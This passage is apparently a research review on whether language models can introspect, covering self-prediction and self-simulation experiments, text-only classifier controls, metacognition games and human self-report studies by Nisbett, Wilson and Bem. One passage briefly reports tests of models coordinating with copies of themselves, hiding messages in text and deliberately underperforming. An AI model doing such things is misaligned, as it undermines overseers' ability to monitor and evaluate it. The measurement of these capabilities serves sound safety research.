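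Their experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user, gave weaker evidence of self-knowledge. They asked models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama, trained on its own behavior, was right 74.5% of the time against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time. So Llama predicted itself well, but no better than GPT-4o did. Without this cross-prediction control, Llama's 74.5% would have looked like better evidence of self-knowledge than the 48.5% in the main experiment.

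In the example the researchers print, the model's first answer is already in the conversation, so the model only has to work out its next reply, not simulate a whole conversation. A model that can simulate short answers should be able to do that. Llama may have relied on cues such as the difficulty of the question, which GPT-4o could use equally well, and simulation may have added little. The models also had no advantage when asked whether a user's stated opinion had influenced them. That case is harder to simulate because the model would have to compute its answer as if the opinion were absent while the opinion is still in the prompt.

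We would expect this lack of broad transfer if training improved simulation and little else. The researchers gave their models the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. As a control, they trained another GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the task format without having to use knowledge about itself. The model trained on self-prediction scored 0.48 overall and the control 0.49. On predicting the model's own next tokens, a task nearly the same as the training, the self-prediction model scored 0.41 and the control 0.26. Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve the model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, hide messages in text, or deliberately underperform.

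Laine and colleagues, who created the dataset, had already found a similar divide in models without special training. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarizes their results, several models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but all were barely above chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow.

### Evidence about the mechanism

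Binder and colleagues suggested testing their "Fuji" conjecture in open-weight models, but nobody seems to have published a direct causal test on the self-prediction task. Several later experiments provide evidence about parts of the mechanism.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report the closest evidence of self-simulation in *From Simulation to Enaction*, working mainly with Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model open-ended prompts, such as asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Over 50 completions of each prompt, the chat version concentrated on far fewer topics than the version without chat training. The chat version had apparently selected a topic before writing its first word.

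The researchers then asked the model to answer a question and afterwards to say whether someone had prefilled its answer, meaning written the opening for it. As a model processes text, it stores a record of each word and uses it when processing later words. The researchers replaced the stored record of an open-ended question with the record of a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. Models that had freely chosen another food now claimed that their answer had been prefilled. The swap could produce this false claim in all eight subject areas, though in some only at certain moments.

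They also did the reverse in five areas, changing the stored record to match an opening they had prefilled. The probability that the model called the opening prefilled, which had been between .56 and .99, fell below .01 in four areas and to .16 in the fifth. The swaps worked even after the model had finished its answer, so its verdict depended on the stored intention as well as on the text.

This is good causal evidence that a model can hold an intended topic internally and use it in a report, which self-simulation requires. But the model could read its answer when it gave the verdict. The experiment did not test whether a model can predict a property of an answer it has not yet written, which is harder.

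How far ahead models compute their answers also matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested this in models writing rhymes, by copying internal activity from a run with one rhyme into a run with another and checking whether the rhyme changed. Copying activity at the last word of a line changed the rhyme in the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. Copying it at the line break that follows changed the rhyme in Gemma but not in Qwen or Llama. Qwen and Llama seem to keep drawing on the earlier rhyme word as they write, rather than carrying a plan forward to the start of the new line. If that is typical, a model has not yet computed much of a long answer when it has to report on it, which would help explain the failures with stories and reviews.

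Some reports about later behavior seem to involve more than the immediate answer. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's immediate answer to a moral dilemma with its prediction of the answer it would eventually give. They traced 23.9% of the difference to a change in what one layer attends to.

An experiment in *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tested untrained models without asking for a self-report. Researchers showed a model a multiple-choice question, told it that its earlier answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid that option. Several models changed their answers more often in this condition than when they were told only that the earlier response had been lost in transmission.

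Probabilities are available for four of the models. When these models changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice between 43.5% and 73.1% of the time. This is consistent with recomputing the ranking and skipping the top option. But two of the four, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, also became less certain in general, as they would if they had only added noise to their choice. The researchers concluded that, with one exception, the models may have been compensating for an inability to predict their own choices.

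### Can simulation explain reported weights?

Plunkett and colleagues' experiments on attribute weights seem hard to explain by simulation, because a simulated response is a single choice, while a weight describes a pattern across many choices.

Two details of the experiment weaken this objection. The researchers asked the model for the weights behind an unstated choice between two displayed options, which is close to telling it to simulate a choice. They also averaged ten such reports per shopper, each based on a different decision.

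A model could use a crude rule to turn a simulated choice into weights, giving a positive weight to each attribute the chosen option has more of and a negative weight to each it has less of, in proportion to the difference. Suppose it silently picks vacuum B over vacuum A for Jason Bourne. B has more suction than A but less noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration, so the model would report a positive weight for suction and negative weights for everything else. Some of these weights may be wrong, since Bourne may like long hoses but have put up with a short one to get more suction. These errors vary between pairs of vacuums, so they partly cancel out over ten pairs.

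The following estimate of how well this rule would do is a new calculation, not one from the papers. It assumes the five weights, w, and the five differences between the options, d, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The model picks A if the weighted sum w·d is positive and B if it is negative. It then reports d if it picked A and −d if it picked B.

Averaged over many pairs, these reports point in the direction of w, because the part of d that lies along w always ends up positive while the other parts cancel. The correlation of a single report with the true weights is

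√(2/π) × E|w| / 5 ≈ 0.798 × 2.128 / 5 ≈ .34,

where E|w| is the average length of a vector of five such weights. A single report is thus a poor guide. But two reports based on different pairs correlate with each other at only (2/π)/5, or about .13, so most of the error in one is independent of the error in the other. The average of ten reports has a variance of 1/10 + 9/10 × .127 ≈ .215, and its correlation with the true weights is .34/√.215, or about .73.

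| Reports averaged | Correlation with the true weights if the model simulates one choice per report |
|---|---|
| 1 | .34 |
| 2 | .45 |
| 5 | .62 |
| 10 | .73 |
| 50 | .89 |
| No limit | .95 |

The shoppers' weights came from a uniform distribution, which raises the figures for one and ten reports slightly, to about .35 and .75. Mistakes in the simulation would lower both figures. With normal weights, if the silent choice went against the model's real preference one time in five, at random, the average of ten reports would have a correlation of .54.

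Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of .54 for GPT-4o before report training and .74 after it. Their resemblance to the calculated correlations is weak evidence for simulation, because the error rate of one in five is simply the one that gives .54, and because the researchers compared the reports with weights estimated from choices, which contain errors of their own. The calculation does show that simulating one choice at a time could produce correlations in this range, so they don't rule out simulation.

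The experiment's controls don't rule out self-simulation either. The base models did badly at reporting the new weights, but they would have been simulating choices based on their own preferences, not on Macbeth's. Simulation uses whatever preferences the model has, so it would work with random weights and with native preferences such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. Like the template, simulation could therefore by itself explain the improvement on both instilled and native preferences. The report training would have taught the model to convert a silent choice into five numbers, and the model could apply that skill to any shopper.

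Simulation is a less promising explanation for the self-reports produced with introspection adapters. A general question about unusual characteristics does not contain a situation to simulate, so the model would have to invent one. It could discover a habit of mentioning tidal pools by simulating its response to almost any prompt, but to discover that it inserts errors when correcting spelling, it would have to think of simulating a spelling correction task.

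### How to test for it

The easiest way to test the simulation account of the weights is to remove the condos from the prompt. If the model reports Macbeth's weights just as well without them, it cannot be relying on a choice between displayed condos. But removing them also changes the prompt in other ways, so a better test would display two identical condos. The format would stay the same, but a choice between them would contain no information about the weights. If the condos differed only in ceiling height, simulating the choice could reveal whether Macbeth likes high ceilings but nothing about his other preferences. A model might still imagine condos of its own, so a good score under these conditions would refute only the version of simulation in the calculation.

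Individual reports offer another test. If the model retrieves a stored fact about Macbeth, its ten reports should be much alike, and averaging should improve them only a little. If it simulates one choice per report, the reports should differ from pair to pair, agree with one another at only about .13, and improve with averaging roughly as in the table. Pairs that force a trade-off would be especially informative. When Bourne likes long hoses but the better vacuum has a short one, simulation should produce a negative report for hose reach, while accurate stored knowledge should produce a positive one. Plunkett and colleagues have put their data online, so if the files keep the ten reports separate, part of this test would not require new experiments.

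Researchers could test for self-simulation by lengthening a model's output while keeping its decision the same. The model might answer A or B immediately in one condition and write a sentence about the weather first in the other. If its choice stays the same but it predicts that choice less accurately in the second condition, simulation becomes more plausible. The comparison also needs another model trained to predict the first model's choices in both conditions, because delayed answers may be harder for anyone to predict. Binder and colleagues found that models failed to predict their own long outputs, but this doesn't establish simulation, since the long and short tasks also differed in subject and in the property the models had to predict.

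The most direct test would be to change the intermediate answer. In an open-weight model that correctly predicts "u" for the mountain question, researchers could look for activity representing "Fuji" in the middle layers and replace it with activity representing "Everest". If the model is simulating itself, it should now output "v", while its answers to unrelated spelling questions should stay the same. If it still outputs "u", either it reached the letter some other way or the researchers missed a second copy of "Fuji". A convincing test would therefore also have to show that the replacement works when the model simply completes the sentence.

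### Is simulation a kind of introspection?

Binder and colleagues treat simulation as a natural mechanism for introspection, and it can qualify under their definition. Plunkett and colleagues call it "a very specific and limited kind of introspection". *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) drops the traditional requirement that introspection be immediate, partly because some philosophers and psychologists doubt that human introspection is immediate. This looser definition makes it easier to count simulation as introspection. A person who is asked what she would order at a restaurant may picture the menu and notice what appeals to her. We would normally say that she knows her own tastes, even though she had to imagine making the choice to find out.

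The case against calling self-simulation introspection is that it meets only one of Singh and colleagues' two requirements. It involves privileged access but, as in the Fuji example, doesn't require the model to represent its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also distinguishes a model's skill at modeling itself from explicit awareness of its own processing. It attributes the skill to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, which might help the model predict its own behavior even if it never computes the exact response.

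Song and colleagues' standard is even harder for simulation to meet, because an outsider can run Llama on the unfinished sentence and get the letter more reliably with about the same computation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks therefore have no practical use. The reported weights lose their apparent advantage by this standard if the model produces each report by simulating one choice, because an outsider could watch it make ten choices, apply the same crude rule, and reach the same .73.

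## Cues in the wording of the question

A model needs no information about itself to follow a cue in a question's wording, whereas simulating its answer at least requires using its own parameters. If someone shows a model a long chemistry problem full of symbols and asks whether it would get it right, "probably not" is a good guess about almost anyone. Questions about temptation are similar. If someone asks a model whether it would read a colleague's private messages to finish a task sooner, the wording makes it clear that the proper answer is no, and if the model usually behaves well, that answer will usually be true.

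The wording of a question about influence can point the model to the influence. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published experiment, asked two Claude models for 30 numerical estimates. A prompt might include a planted number, such as a claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the real figure. In 52 of the 60 combinations of model and problem, the planted number moved the typical estimate toward it by less than 15%, or not at all. Yet when asked for anything in the prompt that "could bias" the estimate, the models named the planted number in at least 98% of trials on those 52 combinations.

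That answer is arguably correct, since such a sentence could bias someone, but it doesn't show whether the sentence biased this model. When the experimenters asked what had actually changed the estimate, the models named the planted number in only 5% to 9% of trials. They named it in 42% of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved at least 15% toward it and in 4.5% of the rest. This suggests some selectivity, but in seven of the eight affected combinations the typical estimate was exactly the planted number, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the prompt with the estimate.

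### What a text-only predictor can show

To test for wording cues, researchers can build a predictor that is given only the text of the question. If it is as accurate as the self-reports, their accuracy is not evidence of introspective access, because a model without access could do equally well. This result doesn't show that the model lacks access either. A man who says that a tiger in his kitchen would frighten him may well be introspecting, even though we could have predicted his answer without asking.

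The predictor has to be relatively simple for the test to be fair, since one that could run a copy of the model would get everything right. Researchers therefore often use a linear classifier on the model's input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model assigns to words, or pieces of words, before its layers process them. The embedding of "Rome" is the same in every sentence, so it contains nothing about how the model handles a particular question.

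### Labels taken from the model's own activity

Singh and colleagues used such classifiers to re-examine two studies in which the correct answers came from inside the model. (They also re-examined experiments on whether models notice when researchers alter their internal states.)

The first study, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), borrowed the idea of neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to influence it. The researchers gave models short first-person descriptions of good and bad conduct. At one layer, they recorded the internal activity each sentence produced as a list of numbers, *h*. They chose a direction, *w*, and labeled each sentence by whether the weighted sum *w·h* was high or low. The model saw a series of labeled sentences and then had to label a new one, without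 being told what the labels meant.

One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. Models learned to predict the labels for both kinds of direction. They did best with the moral direction, and among the principal components they did better with those that explained more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report some of their own activity.

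A model can learn the moral labels by associating one of them with bad behavior, and the component labels might also correlate with something visible in the text, such as its length. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average of the embeddings in each sentence. This average ignores word order and context, but it still differs between "I told my baby I loved her" and "I told my baby I hated her". With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B's own predictions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they predicted the first component almost perfectly. Most components have little to do with morality, but they can apparently still be predicted from the text.

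The second study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), examined conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt claims. A prompt might claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which is really a Nissan, and then ask who made it. The researchers took the model's internal states at many layers and positions while it reasoned. They inserted each state into a separate run of the model that began "Sure, I'll tell you about" and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. An answer's "belief dominance" was the share of states that produced its name.

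The researchers sorted these scores into low, medium and high. They showed a model 30 labeled questions, ten for each label, and asked it to label new questions without answering them. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, accuracy ranged from .42 to .54. On a harder task, identifying what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored .39 to .43 and Llama only .34 to .35. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues thought the factual results suggested self-monitoring because they saw no superficial pattern that would reveal the labels.

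Singh and colleagues' classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, so they could not detect that the prompt contained a false claim. One version used the subject of the question and the false answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other used the true and false answers (Nissan and Fiat). The table gives their accuracy on the factual questions, first on a test set with the natural mix of labels and then on one with equal numbers of each label.

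| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural mix of labels** | | | | |
| Model's own report | .46 | .54 | .48 | .42 |
| Classifier: subject and false answer | .50 | .55 | .57 | .50 |
| Classifier: true and false answers | .49 | .57 | .55 | .48 |
| **Equal numbers of each label** | | | | |
| Model's own report | .47 | .39 | .45 | .41 |
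| Classifier: subject and false answer | .49 | .51 | .53 | .50 |
| Classifier: true and false answers | .50 | .54 | .52 | .48 |

Both classifiers scored higher than the model in every column, although some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Llama's best result falls especially far on the balanced test, from .54 to .39, apparently because much of it depended on some labels being more common than others.

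The comparison is limited because the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from only 30. The results show that the names contain the information, but not that 30 examples are enough to extract it. They may be enough for a language model, which already has a lot of information about names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the cue is something as simple as how often a name appears in text.

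The other weakness is that the table compares overall accuracy. A classifier and a self-report could each be right on a different half of the questions, in which case the report would add information the classifier lacks. A more sensitive test would check whether the report still predicts the label once we know the classifier's answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out superficial patterns. They kept the text the same but inserted an internal state that encoded the false answer, expecting that a model relying on surface patterns would not change its ratings. Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high 47% of the time, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that if Gemma estimates dominance from the names, changing its internal representation of a name would change the estimate too.

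### Arbitrary directions

For the moral labels, Singh and colleagues used a different control, randomly shuffling the labels among the sentences before training the probe that finds the direction *w*. (Shuffling the correct answers in self-report training is a separate control, which tests for reporting habits.) The probe still finds a direction that labels every sentence based on the model's activity, but the labels no longer correspond to morality. Llama's accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label.

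An arbitrary direction is a fair target because the label still depends on *h* in the same way. Someone who can see a dial can learn to say whether it reads above 37, even if 37 means nothing to them. If a model can report its activity only when the label matches something in the text, its reports more likely come from the text.

The best objection is that an arbitrary direction may be too unnatural to report. A woman can say that she is anxious, but not whether a random weighted sum of her neurons' firing rates is above average. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can report only a small part of their activity. They compare this with neuroscience findings that feedback is easier to learn from when it follows patterns the recorded neurons already produce. So a model that fails to report arbitrary directions may still have access to natural ones. But natural directions often correspond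 to something in the text, so this kind of experiment can't easily provide evidence of access.

The number of examples also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, *h* consists of 4,096 numbers, and the model saw at most 499 labeled sentences. Even a system that could read *h* perfectly would have to work out *w* from those examples. As a rough new calculation, suppose that activity varies equally and independently in all *d* dimensions, and that the system estimates *w* by averaging the *N* examples, counting those with a low label as negative. Its expected accuracy on new sentences is about

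½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ² = (2/π) / (2/π + *d*/*N*).

With 499 examples, this comes to only 59%. Perfect access should score higher because real activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions, but a score near chance is still weaker evidence against access than it first appears.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Singh and colleagues repeated the test on a Qwen model with a context window long enough to hold more examples than *h* has dimensions. With that many examples, the same formula gives at least 71%, but accuracy on the arbitrary direction was still low. A shortage of examples therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, which leaves unnaturalness as the main defense.

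Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could shift their activity toward a label on request, and there too the labeled examples showed the models their target. Aoki and colleagues removed this cue by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and giving them only a score after each turn. On neutral film-review sentences, the measured positivity rose whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Across four models and three datasets, the feedback had small and inconsistent effects. The test is demanding because a model has to discover the target by trial and error, but the results suggest that the earlier control depended heavily on visible cues.

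### Delegation and second chances

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' decisions instead of their self-reports. In the delegation game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions that show how good the teammate is. A model that can sense its own confidence should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate.

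A model that merely recognizes difficult questions should do the same. To separate the two possibilities, Ackerman measured partial correlations, which show how strongly two things are related after removing what other variables predict. Those variables included the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

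Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between answering correctly in an earlier test and choosing to answer in the game never exceeded about .3. A more sensitive measure, which used the model's uncertainty as estimated from the probabilities it had given to the answer options, reached nearly .5 for the best model. Both results suggest some access to confidence, but surface cues often predicted the decisions as well or better.

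Models also followed misleading cues, which made up nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

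Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their stated confidence depended more on surface cues, and less on their measured uncertainty, than their decisions in the game did. If this holds more widely, wording cues are particularly likely to affect self-reports.

The controls cover only the cues Ackerman thought to measure, and Ackerman grants that others may remain. A model might also have learned in training which kinds of question it is bad at. Or it might answer simply because an answer is more probable as its next word than the option to delegate, without any judgment of confidence. When the models chose only whether to answer or delegate, the effect was smaller but generally remained.

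The controls may also remove too much. A model's estimate of how many people know an answer could depend on whether the model itself knows it, as people's estimates often do. Controlling for that estimate would then hide some of the model's genuine access to its own knowledge.

The second-chance game from the interim report *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* has a similar problem. In this test, a model has to replace an earlier answer that it cannot see. In the published version, three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets in ways that random choice, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

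A wording cue could still help these models. If a question makes option B look tempting, anyone told that the earlier answer was wrong might guess that it was B and choose the next most plausible option. That would produce the observed preference for second choices without any knowledge of what this particular model had answered. Having a different model play the same game on GPT-4o's behalf would help settle whether this explanation is right.

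### Changing the question or the model

Researchers can change the question so that the cue no longer gives the right answer, instead of measuring the cue's effect and subtracting it. Suppose we ask a hypothetical model, A, whether it would take each of 100 gambles, half of which have descriptions that sound alarming. A turns down 40 of the 50 alarming gambles and accepts 40 of the 50 others. A rule that predicts refusal whenever a description sounds alarming is right 80 times, without any information about A. Suppose also that A's own reports are right 70% of the time, whatever the wording, because it has real but imperfect introspective access.

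Paraphrasing the questions shows whether a model is reacting to particular words. But an alarming gamble usually still sounds alarming when reworded, so the rule still scores 80%. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the question's meaning, for example by replacing "could bias" with "actually changed".

Reversing the polarity means also asking whether A would turn the gamble down. This exposes a model that always says "yes", since it will get one version of each question wrong. But the alarm rule reverses its answer and still scores 80%. A model with real access might do worse if it misreads negations.

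Matching gambles for alarm lowers the alarm rule's score to 50%. We pair each of the ten alarming gambles that A accepts with an equally alarming one that it declines, and each of the ten mild gambles that it declines with an equally mild one that it accepts. The rule gives the same answer for both gambles in a pair, so it is right about only one of them. But other cues may still predict A's choices. Suppose one gamble in each pair states its stakes in dollars, and A accepts that gamble in 14 of the 20 pairs. A rule based on dollars then scores 70%. The two gambles in a pair always differ somewhere in their text, because otherwise A, at temperature 0, would have treated them alike.

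The strongest design keeps the questions identical and changes the model. Suppose we train a second model, B, to accept every gamble that A declines and decline every gamble that A accepts. The alarm rule is right 80% of the time about A and 20% of the time about B, an average of 50%. Any other rule that uses only the question's text also averages 50%, however subtle its cues, because it predicts the same answer for both models and that answer is correct for exactly one of them.

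| Test | Best text-only rule in the example | Reports with partial access |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 80% | 70% |
| Paraphrases | 80% | 70% |
| Reversed polarity | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs matched for alarm | 70% | 70% |
| Same questions, opposite models | 50% | 70% |

On the original questions, the reports with real access look worse than the rule without any. Only the last test separates them clearly, and it doesn't require us to know what the cues are. (Asking the same questions about AI agents in general would test for a different shortcut, general knowledge of how models behave.)

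If the two models differ on a share *q* of the questions, a rule that uses only the question text can have an average accuracy of at most 1 − *q*/2 across them. For example, the limit is 70% for models that differ on 60% of the questions. If researchers count only the questions on which the models differ, the limit is always 50%.

If model A declined every gamble and model B accepted every one, training might have made B more inclined to say "yes" in general, and that tendency alone would make its reports accurate. This problem doesn't arise if each model accepts about half of the gambles, but different ones.

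Plunkett and colleagues' random weights come close to this design. Training a second model on the same shoppers, with the sign of every weight reversed, would complete it. If a text-only predictor's guesses correlated at .3 with the first set of weights, they would correlate at −.3 with the second, for an average of zero. Accurate reports from both models would rule out wording cues, but not stored self-descriptions.

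## Human self-report as inference

Psychologists faced much the same problem with human self-reports long before language models existed. Most people can say at once why they like a colleague or took a job, and they are often right. But a stranger who knew the circumstances could often give the same explanation. People may therefore explain their own behavior the way they explain other people's, by applying a theory about what makes people act.

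In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, when people are asked how something influenced them, they judge how plausible that influence is and report the result. If a stranger hits you and walks away, you will correctly say that you dislike him because he hit you. You can know this because a blow is an obvious cause of dislike, without having to observe the dislike forming.

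### Influences that people miss

One of their main examples is a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hang from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other, and the task is to tie them together. Once people had found the easier solutions, such as lengthening a cord, Maier asked for another, and most were stuck. He then walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

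When Maier asked people how they had thought of the solution, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that even the people who named the right hint did so by introspection.

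In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make "Tide" a more likely answer. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. But the students almost never mentioned the cues when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

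Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the target answer without the cue, the cue caused the answer for only about half of those who gave it, and the student whose mother uses Tide may be in the other half. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right to think something else mattered more.

The researchers could still estimate how many students a cue had influenced. Suppose that 8 of 40 students say "Tide" after seeing the cue and 4 of 40 say it without the cue. The cue then influenced about four students, though nobody can tell which four. When the researchers asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the cues had probably affected their answers. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had experienced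 one. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, which means that nobody reported an influence for some words, while for others many more students reported one than had probably experienced it.

### The observer comparison

Nisbett and Wilson also compared students' reports about which word cues had affected which of their answers with the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the experiment, because mistakes alone do not show where a report comes from. The outsiders' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects.

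The same thing happened when students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. A description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted almost exactly the effect the others reported.

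Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most detailed comparison of self-reports with outsiders' predictions. Women read a long job application from a would-be counselor at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would later meet. They measured each detail's actual effect on four judgments by comparing ratings with and without it. The readers then reported how each detail had influenced them, while outsiders who had seen only a summary of each detail said how it would influence their own judgments.

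| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, and outsiders were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Bellows had expected this because everyone in a culture learns what should count as a sign of intelligence. On the other judgments, outsiders did about as badly as readers.

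Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. Cross-prediction and text-only classifiers apply a similar standard to language models, and so do Blandfort and Pawar when they ask a model about AI agents in general instead of about itself.

Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five details, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If we treat the five details as a sample of all the details that might have mattered, our own rough calculation gives a 95% interval of −.85 to .91 for the correlation of .14. Combining the three judgments on which readers did badly narrows the interval only to −.68 to .65. The agreement between readers and outsiders is better supported, with a combined interval of .71 to .98. The real uncertainty is probably greater,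 because the same people made all four judgments. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that readers and outsiders think alike than that readers are wrong about themselves.

### What a tie can show

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly, and stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute.

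Group averages can hide self-knowledge. Suppose an applicant's good looks raise liking by two points in half of the readers and lower it by one point in the rest, for an average effect of half a point. If every reader reports her own reaction perfectly, the average report is also half a point. An outsider who guesses half a point matches that average but is wrong by a point and a half about every reader. Averaging cannot explain the poor reports about liking, because perfect individual reports would have averaged out to the actual effect. But it may have hidden things readers knew about their own judgments of intelligence that the outsiders did not.

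The charge that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's account is only partly fair. They say people report accurately when they apply a correct theory and inaccurately when they misapply one, which does seem to cover every case. But under their standard for awareness, people could prove them wrong by explaining their own behavior more accurately than outside observers do. They then weaken the standard by allowing that people know private facts about themselves, such as what they were paying attention to or intended to do. A man who knows that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back can explain his irritation better than an observer can. Nisbett and Wilson count this as access to mental "content", not to the process that produced the irritation. The distinction is reasonable, but a determined skeptic could use it to explain away almost any advantage people have over observers.

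Smith and Miller also suspected that the argument was protecting a favored theory. In one study, Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo and told them that it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. The insomniacs reported falling asleep 28% faster, supposedly because they now blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of on their worries. But in interviews, almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it, which could be evidence that they had never blamed it. Smith and Miller point out that if people cannot report such processes, the interviews do not count against the theory. Nisbett and Wilson had already answered that something about the experimenters' instructions must have changed people's sleep, whatever the process, and that people did not mention it. That answer shows that people missed a cause, but not that they missed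 the particular process the theory describes.

As with the text-only classifiers, even a perfect tie would show only that the self-reports did not need a special source; it would not rule one out. In a 1988 review, the psychologist Peter White similarly questioned whether the accuracy of people's causal reports can settle whether they have introspective access.

Shared errors are better evidence of a shared method than shared correct answers, because different methods can easily lead to the same correct answer but probably not to the same unusual errors. The agreement on liking is therefore better evidence for a shared theory than the closer agreement on intelligence. Researchers who compare a model's self-reports with an outsider's predictions could likewise check whether both make the same errors, as well as which is right more often.

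### Attitudes inferred from behavior

The comparison with outsiders had a precedent in Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967, 1972), which holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. In one of his examples, a man asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he supposes so, since he is always eating it.

Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment in which students did a boring task and then told someone that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 for saying so later rated the task more highly than those who received $20. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the $1 students changed their opinion of the task to relieve the discomfort of having lied for so little. But when Bem described the situation to outsiders, they guessed that the $1 student had liked the task more. He argued that the students and the outsiders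 could both have reasoned that a person who praises a task for a dollar probably means it.

A later experiment by Bem and Keith McConnell fits this account. Students who chose to write an essay against their own opinion shifted toward the essay's position. When the researchers asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while students in the control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

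In a passage that Greenwald (1975) discusses, Bem limited his claim to say that people infer their attitudes from behavior only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Reminding people of their original attitude at the start of an experiment should therefore increase attitude change if dissonance theory is right and reduce it if self-perception theory is right. Greenwald argued that such experiments could not show which theory was right.

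Peter Carruthers extended the idea in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He proposes that people understand their own attitudes with the same faculty they use to interpret others, but with more evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. For example, a woman who hears herself think "not him again" interprets this as dislike, so quickly that it feels like direct knowledge. On his account, the extra evidence explains how people can know themselves better than others know them, even though they are still inferring. Singh and colleagues mention another indirect route, defended by the philosopher Alex Byrne, in which you find out whether you believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain. On both accounts, an accurate self-report can be an inference.

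Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. A language model could make a similar inference when its behavior is in the same conversation. For example, *Missing the Subject* argues that a model that correctly estimates its own temperature setting might be inferring it from its past behavior. In a fresh context, the model has no behavior to observe, but it could instead use a simulated choice or traces of the training choices in its parameters.

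### Reasons for choices that people did not make

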